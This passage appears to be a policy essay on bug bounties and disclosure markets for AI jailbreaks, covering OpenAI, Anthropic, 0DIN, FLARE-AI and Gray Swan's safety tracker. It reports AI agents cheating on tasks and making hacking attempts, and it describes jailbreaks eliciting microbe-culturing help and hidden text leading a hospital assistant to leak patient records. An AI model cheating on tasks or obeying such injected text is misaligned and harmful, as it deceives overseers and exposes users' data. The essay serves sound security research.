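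Prices for the most serious jailbreaks have risen. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and its later *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000. Both programmes tested safeguards before their public release so that Anthropic could fix any flaws first. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025 on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

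In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Higher rewards fit Davies' account that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, but developers may also be paying more because stronger models could do more harm.

Ordinary jailbreaks are much cheaper. In June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards and $15,000 for extracting its weights. 0DIN's October terms rate jailbreaks from low to high severity, so a high-severity one could earn up to $5,000.

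### The terms of sale

The table compares OpenAI's programme with 0DIN's two sets of rules and Google's reward programme for AI flaws. The details of Google's programme come from a survey by Longpre and colleagues.

| | OpenAI's Bio Bounty | 0DIN, flaws in models | 0DIN, flaws in applications | Google's AI reward programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, possibly less for partial success | Up to $15,000 | Up to $15,000 | Rewards for flaws within its scope |
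| Secrecy | Non-disclosure agreement | Until 0DIN publishes | Until 0DIN publishes | Coordinated disclosure, so Google hears first |
| Publication | No date promised | When 0DIN decides that mainstream models are no longer materially affected | Up to 120 days after 0DIN reaches the maker | Possible, through coordinated disclosure |
| Notice to other affected developers | None promised | 0DIN tries to contact "the affected vendor" | 0DIN tries to contact the maker | A process for sharing exists, with little evidence that rivals hear |
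| Access for subscribers before publication | Not a subscription service | Neither promised nor ruled out | Neither promised nor ruled out | Not a subscription service |

0DIN's privacy notice covers both its payments to researchers and its payments from customers, and its *Bug Bounty Program* advertises "real-time GenAI intelligence on emerging threats". Mozilla's general terms let Mozilla use everything that researchers submit. If customers received a jailbreak before it was published, a bank among them could block it early, as TippingPoint's customers could block attacks on software. Sharing it early would also add the same risk of a leak.

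### One jailbreak offered to two buyers

Suppose the researcher goes to OpenAI's Bio Bounty with her paragraph, which makes three companies' chatbots explain how to culture a dangerous microbe. She applies by sending her name, affiliation and experience. If OpenAI accepts her, she signs a non-disclosure agreement before testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt in the previous round to get answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If the current round works the same way and her paragraph passes, she can earn $50,000 and OpenAI can improve its safeguards.

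OpenAI does not promise to tell the other two developers. It could pass the paragraph to them through the Frontier Model Forum if they are members, but the researcher would probably need OpenAI's permission to warn them herself. She could argue that the agreement doesn't cover something she found before signing it, but few people would want to risk that dispute with a company about to pay them $50,000. If one of the other chatbots is Grok, whose developer isn't in the Forum, its users may remain exposed until someone else finds the same text.

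If she goes to 0DIN instead, she first sends a summary and a list of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN's staff tell her whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what they would pay. This eases the problem Arrow described, because she learns the likely price before revealing the text. But she still has to hand over the full details before she has a contract, and 0DIN can decide not to pay.

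0DIN tries to check the flaw within two weeks and pays within 30 days of reaching an agreement. It then sends the affected developer an overview, and the developer can ask for the full report. The researcher has to list every affected model, but 0DIN's terms refer to a single "affected vendor", so it isn't clear whether 0DIN would tell all three developers about the flaw.

She has to keep the jailbreak secret until 0DIN publishes it, and 0DIN alone decides when. If two developers repair their chatbots within a week and the third does nothing, the jailbreak could stay secret for years. 0DIN could also publish too early for a school running an older open-weight model, if it releases the text once mainstream models are safe but the school's copy still has the flaw.

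0DIN sets a firmer deadline for flaws in applications. Suppose the researcher had found hidden text that makes a hospital's AI assistant send out patient records. If she signed a contract on day 20 and 0DIN reached the assistant's maker that day, the maker would have at most 120 days, until day 140. If the maker ignored three messages over two weeks, 0DIN would publish within 30 days. The Zero Day Initiative also normally allows 120 days for ordinary software. A fixed deadline makes more sense for these flaws than for jailbreaks, which are harder to repair completely.

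A researcher would struggle to sell the same flaw to both buyers. 0DIN accepts only unreported flaws and excludes anyone who has a business relationship with the company whose product has the flaw. That could rule out someone who has signed OpenAI's agreement.

### Rewards, duplicate reports and small deployers

The best argument for this trade is that it pays people for work that developers need and might not do themselves. Piao and colleagues cite studies of ordinary software in which bounty programmes increased the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than companies' own security spending. That evidence may not fully apply to jailbreaks, because a developer can buy one and still be unable to block every variation of it.

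Buyers also filter reports. Researchers who test AI systems told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in the prompt or answer could flood a reporting system. 0DIN's staff check each report before contacting a developer, which saves the developer from reading most of the weak ones. A buyer with good contacts may also get an answer when a stranger cannot. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that warned companies that attackers could fool their commercial language systems with imperceptible changes to text. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix their systems at the time.

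Someone still has to settle disputes about whether a result is a flaw, and the buyer has a financial interest in the answer because it pays for the flaw. At a 2024 contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, an independent panel ruled on disputes between participants and the organisers. Such a panel could have helped when Anthropic and a researcher disagreed over whether he had jailbroken Fable 5.

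Prizes can waste a lot of effort. The GPT-5.5 round offered $25,000 only to the first person with a full universal jailbreak. If five equally skilled researchers tried and one was sure to succeed, each could expect to earn $5,000. If each spent the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, together they would spend at least $70,000 for OpenAI to buy one flaw for $25,000. Some might take part anyway out of interest or for the reputation, but people who need the income would have good reason not to.

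0DIN also pays people who report a low-severity flaw after someone else has. The first finder gets the full reward (for example, $500), the second gets half ($250) and the third gets a fifth ($100). 0DIN's records of duplicate reports could also help measure how often jailbreaks are rediscovered.

Small deployers get few direct benefits, since nobody has to warn them about a flaw that a developer has bought. 0DIN does give them a free scanner that tries known attacks on an AI system. It came with 179 tests from the wider community and six from 0DIN's bounty programme, according to daily.dev's *0DIN is open sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. Those six are a small sample of what 0DIN has bought, since at least 130 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7. A school's technician would also need time to run the scanner and deal with what it found.

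There is hardly any independent evidence on whether buying jailbreaks reduces harm. Piao and colleagues studied policies, and Longpre and colleagues compared reporting forms. Neither group tracked purchased jailbreaks to see how quickly developers fixed the flaws or whether criminals used them first. Ransbotham could do similar research on software because SecureWorks supplied attack alerts from its clients' networks. For a hosted chatbot, most of the equivalent records are in the developer's logs, so researchers would need the developer's help. Without those logs, buyers could still publish how many flaws they bought, how many developers they told, and how long repairs took.

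### A single report for every affected developer

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a system that doesn't depend on a buyer, with standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith research, and a centre that notifies every affected developer.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could send each report to the right people. Its staff would tag every report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags they cared about. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to all reports with consequences for cybersecurity. A report about the researcher's paragraph would carry tags for all three chatbots and reach their developers. A school could in principle subscribe to the tag for its own chatbot, though the centre would have to decide whether to send the school the full text or only a warning.

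Some developers had already widened the range of reports they would accept. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists bounty programmes for both its classifiers and ordinary security vulnerabilities. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks of abuse or harm, including those that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Under these programmes, each report still goes to only one developer.

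FLARE-AI, the free reporting form that Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2026, handles part of a notification centre's work. People reporting a flaw first state whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

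Other reports require only six answers, though a researcher can give up to 30. She can then download a machine-readable report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. When she names an affected model, the form lists suggested recipients.

FLARE-AI does not keep the reports, which avoids creating the kind of central store of unrepaired flaws that worried Gold Eagle's critics. But its operators therefore can't check later which developers have repaired a flaw. And because one researcher can easily send the same report to dozens of organisations, each of them may have more weak reports to check. Researchers suggested software that recognises similar reports, which could help.

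In the summer of 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including nine from AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The developers mostly wanted reports to include more detail, such as a link to the conversation, while researchers wanted a shorter form. Some of the experts had not known that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports.

Several of the organisations agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI. This is easier for a developer to promise than warning its rivals, because the researcher still chooses who receives the report. Researchers tried early versions by entering flaws they had already found, and their comments helped improve the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

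### Permission to test

A researcher testing whether a safeguard works usually has to ask a model for something that the developer's terms forbid. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that developers discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. A banned researcher could not check whether a repair worked, and she might also lose an account that she needs for other work.

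In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. That policy does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing the researcher. It may also leave doubt about jailbreak research, because a prompt that gets a model to give advice on microbes doesn't break into a computer system.

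In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and offer researchers legal protection. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety as well as security. It is useful only if developers adopt it, since one company can't authorise tests of another company's model.

A private bounty contract can also give permission to test, but under OpenAI's agreement the researcher must keep her findings secret. A safe harbour adopted by all three developers could let her test their chatbots and warn each of them without having to sell the jailbreak first, though she would still need someone to pay for her time.

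### A company that publishes its customers' scores

Gray Swan runs contests and sells security services to AI companies. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker that compares models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, explains that most public data on models' safety come from their developers. The tracker is meant to give companies independent results to use when choosing a model.

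Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models and results from 17 sets of tests by early December. Anyone may reuse its charts and data if they give credit, whereas licences for expensive threat feeds often forbid subscribers from sharing the contents. A hospital without a security team can use Gray Swan's tracker to compare how well models resist attacks.

The company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This is a good reason, since a model trained on the questions could learn to pass the test without becoming safer. But keeping the tests private also makes them easier to sell, prevents outsiders from repeating them exactly, and leaves the hospital without knowing which prompts to block.

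Many of the attacks come from Gray Swan's public contests. Since September 2024 the company has paid more than $1 million in prizes, and participants have held 8.5 million conversations with models. The contests are a cheap source of attacks for the company, at about 12 cents in prizes per conversation, and most participants presumably earn nothing. Participants don't know which model they are attacking, which makes it harder for them to favour or target a particular developer.

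Gray Swan has a conflict of interest if it publishes scores for companies that pay it. Several developers sponsored its 2025 contest. The tracker's front page links to an independence policy but doesn't list customers beside the scores. According to InternetUA, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places in a test of how often agents cheat on tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan's changelog for 2 December lists a "Meta credit" for this test, so at least one developer may have contributed to a test that ranks developers.

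Gray Swan can also benefit when a model does badly. In its November contest, attempts to break Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 11.4% of the time, the highest rate for any model. The lowest was 0.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. On 2 December the tracker added prompt-injection results for a version of the Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name Gray Swan has used for models it hardens against attack. If Gray Swan sells that protection, a poor score for the original model and a good one for the protected version would both help its business.

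None of this shows that the scores are wrong. FAR.AI's tests in July had also found the best OpenAI and Anthropic models harder to break than Google's and xAI's. The two organisations tested different models in different ways, so their agreement makes a strong bias in favour of OpenAI and Anthropic less likely, but it can't confirm any particular score.

Non-profit evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations, which its policy would require it to disclose. In September 2026 it told the Canadian government about hacking attempts by agents that resembled OpenAI's, which is some evidence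 that the donations had not deterred it from reporting problems.

Transluce follows a standard that requires evaluators to have a policy on conflicts of interest. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside testers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised it for not covering evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argued that it can't address an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will end its access to future models.

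That fear matters most for tests before a model's release, which need the developer's cooperation. Once a model is on public sale, Gray Swan can usually test it without special access, although a developer that is also a customer could still switch to another company.
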